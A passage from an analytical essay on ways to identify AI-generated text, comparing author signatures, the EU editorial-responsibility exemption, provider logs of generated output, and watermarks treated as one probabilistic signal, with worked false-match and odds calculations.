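A signature shows who is prepared to answer for a text, but not who or what wrote it, because an author can sign an essay that Claude wrote. Signatures would stop people from impersonating a known writer. They would also hinder anonymous content farms if platforms favoured signed text and somebody checked that the signers existed. A name alone is very weak evidence of a real author, since all 18 sites in the group described above credited their articles to invented authors with AI-generated portraits.

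Relying on signatures and vouching would disadvantage writers who have nobody to vouch for them or good reason to stay anonymous, such as beginners and whistleblowers, much like the 13 million sites without links in the TrustRank experiment. Many other writers might not bother to sign. 70% of authors at major media sites didn't link a profile to their articles, even to get their photograph into Google's results, so readers can't treat a missing signature as suspicious. Writing software would probably have to sign text automatically. Even then, a signature over a whole article would fail when somebody quoted one paragraph.

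The EU's exemption for text under human editorial responsibility already gives some weight to this kind of accountability. Dias argues in Search Engine Journal that content farms exist because nobody wants to put their name to the text. He may be right about many of them, but the 18 sites with invented authors suggest that a farm can easily make up a name. The exemption will deter such farms only if a regulator asks who the responsible editor is and can find that person.

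Paying an editor to review each page properly would cost a content farm more than a typical page earns, as in the earlier example. A newspaper that already edits its articles pays almost nothing extra, but a small honest publisher may find it harder to choose between paying for review and labelling the text. The exemption covers only the publisher's duty to disclose, so the AI company still has to mark the text.

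### Providers' logs of generated text

An AI company could keep copies of everything its models wrote and compare a suspicious text with those copies by meaning instead of exact wording. A paraphrase that made the same points in the same order might still match. Search engines do something similar when they compare pages to find copied content.

The more answers a company logs, the greater the risk of a false match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company stores a billion answers a day and that a human essay has a one-in-a-trillion chance of falsely matching any particular answer. The chance of a false match is then 0.1% if the essay is checked against one day's answers, and about 31% if it is checked against a year's. A school could reduce the chance to 0.7% by asking the company to check only the week before the deadline, but would then miss a student who generated the essay earlier.

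Logs have an important advantage over watermarks for honest writers, because they would show if a student had pasted in her own draft and asked for corrections. But somebody would have to read her conversation with the chatbot to find out, and the company would have to keep everyone's conversations.

Logs would be most useful against people who use a major company's chatbot and then paraphrase the result. They might miss people who run open models. They might also miss someone who asks one company's model to write the text and another's to rewrite it, unless both companies checked their logs. Because logs would reduce everyone else's privacy, they seem hard to justify for routine checks on homework.

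### A watermark as one signal among several

Google's SpamBrain doesn't depend on any single clue, and a watermark is easier to defend if it is treated as one piece of evidence among several. In OpenAI's test, its watermark detector still caught 17% of texts after a quarter of the words had been changed. If the false positive rate is 1%, finding the watermark multiplies the odds that AI was used by 17. Not finding it lowers those odds by only about 16% (0.83/0.99 ≈ 0.84).

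| Chance of AI text before the test | If the detector finds a watermark | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 4% |
| 50% | 94% | 46% |

A platform might assume a 50% chance that AI was involved in the reviews from an account that opened yesterday and has already posted 200. If it found a watermark, it would have good reason to hold the reviews back, but the absence of one would be no reason to trust them. If the platform assumed a 5% chance for an ordinary customer, it would still be slightly more likely than not, even after finding a watermark, that no AI was involved.

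Used in this way, a watermark mostly catches people who are careless or in a hurry. How much it harms honest writers depends on what the platform counts as AI text. If the platform treats every watermark as a sign of fraud, it will keep penalising people who wrote their own reviews and asked Claude to translate them, however many other signals it adds.
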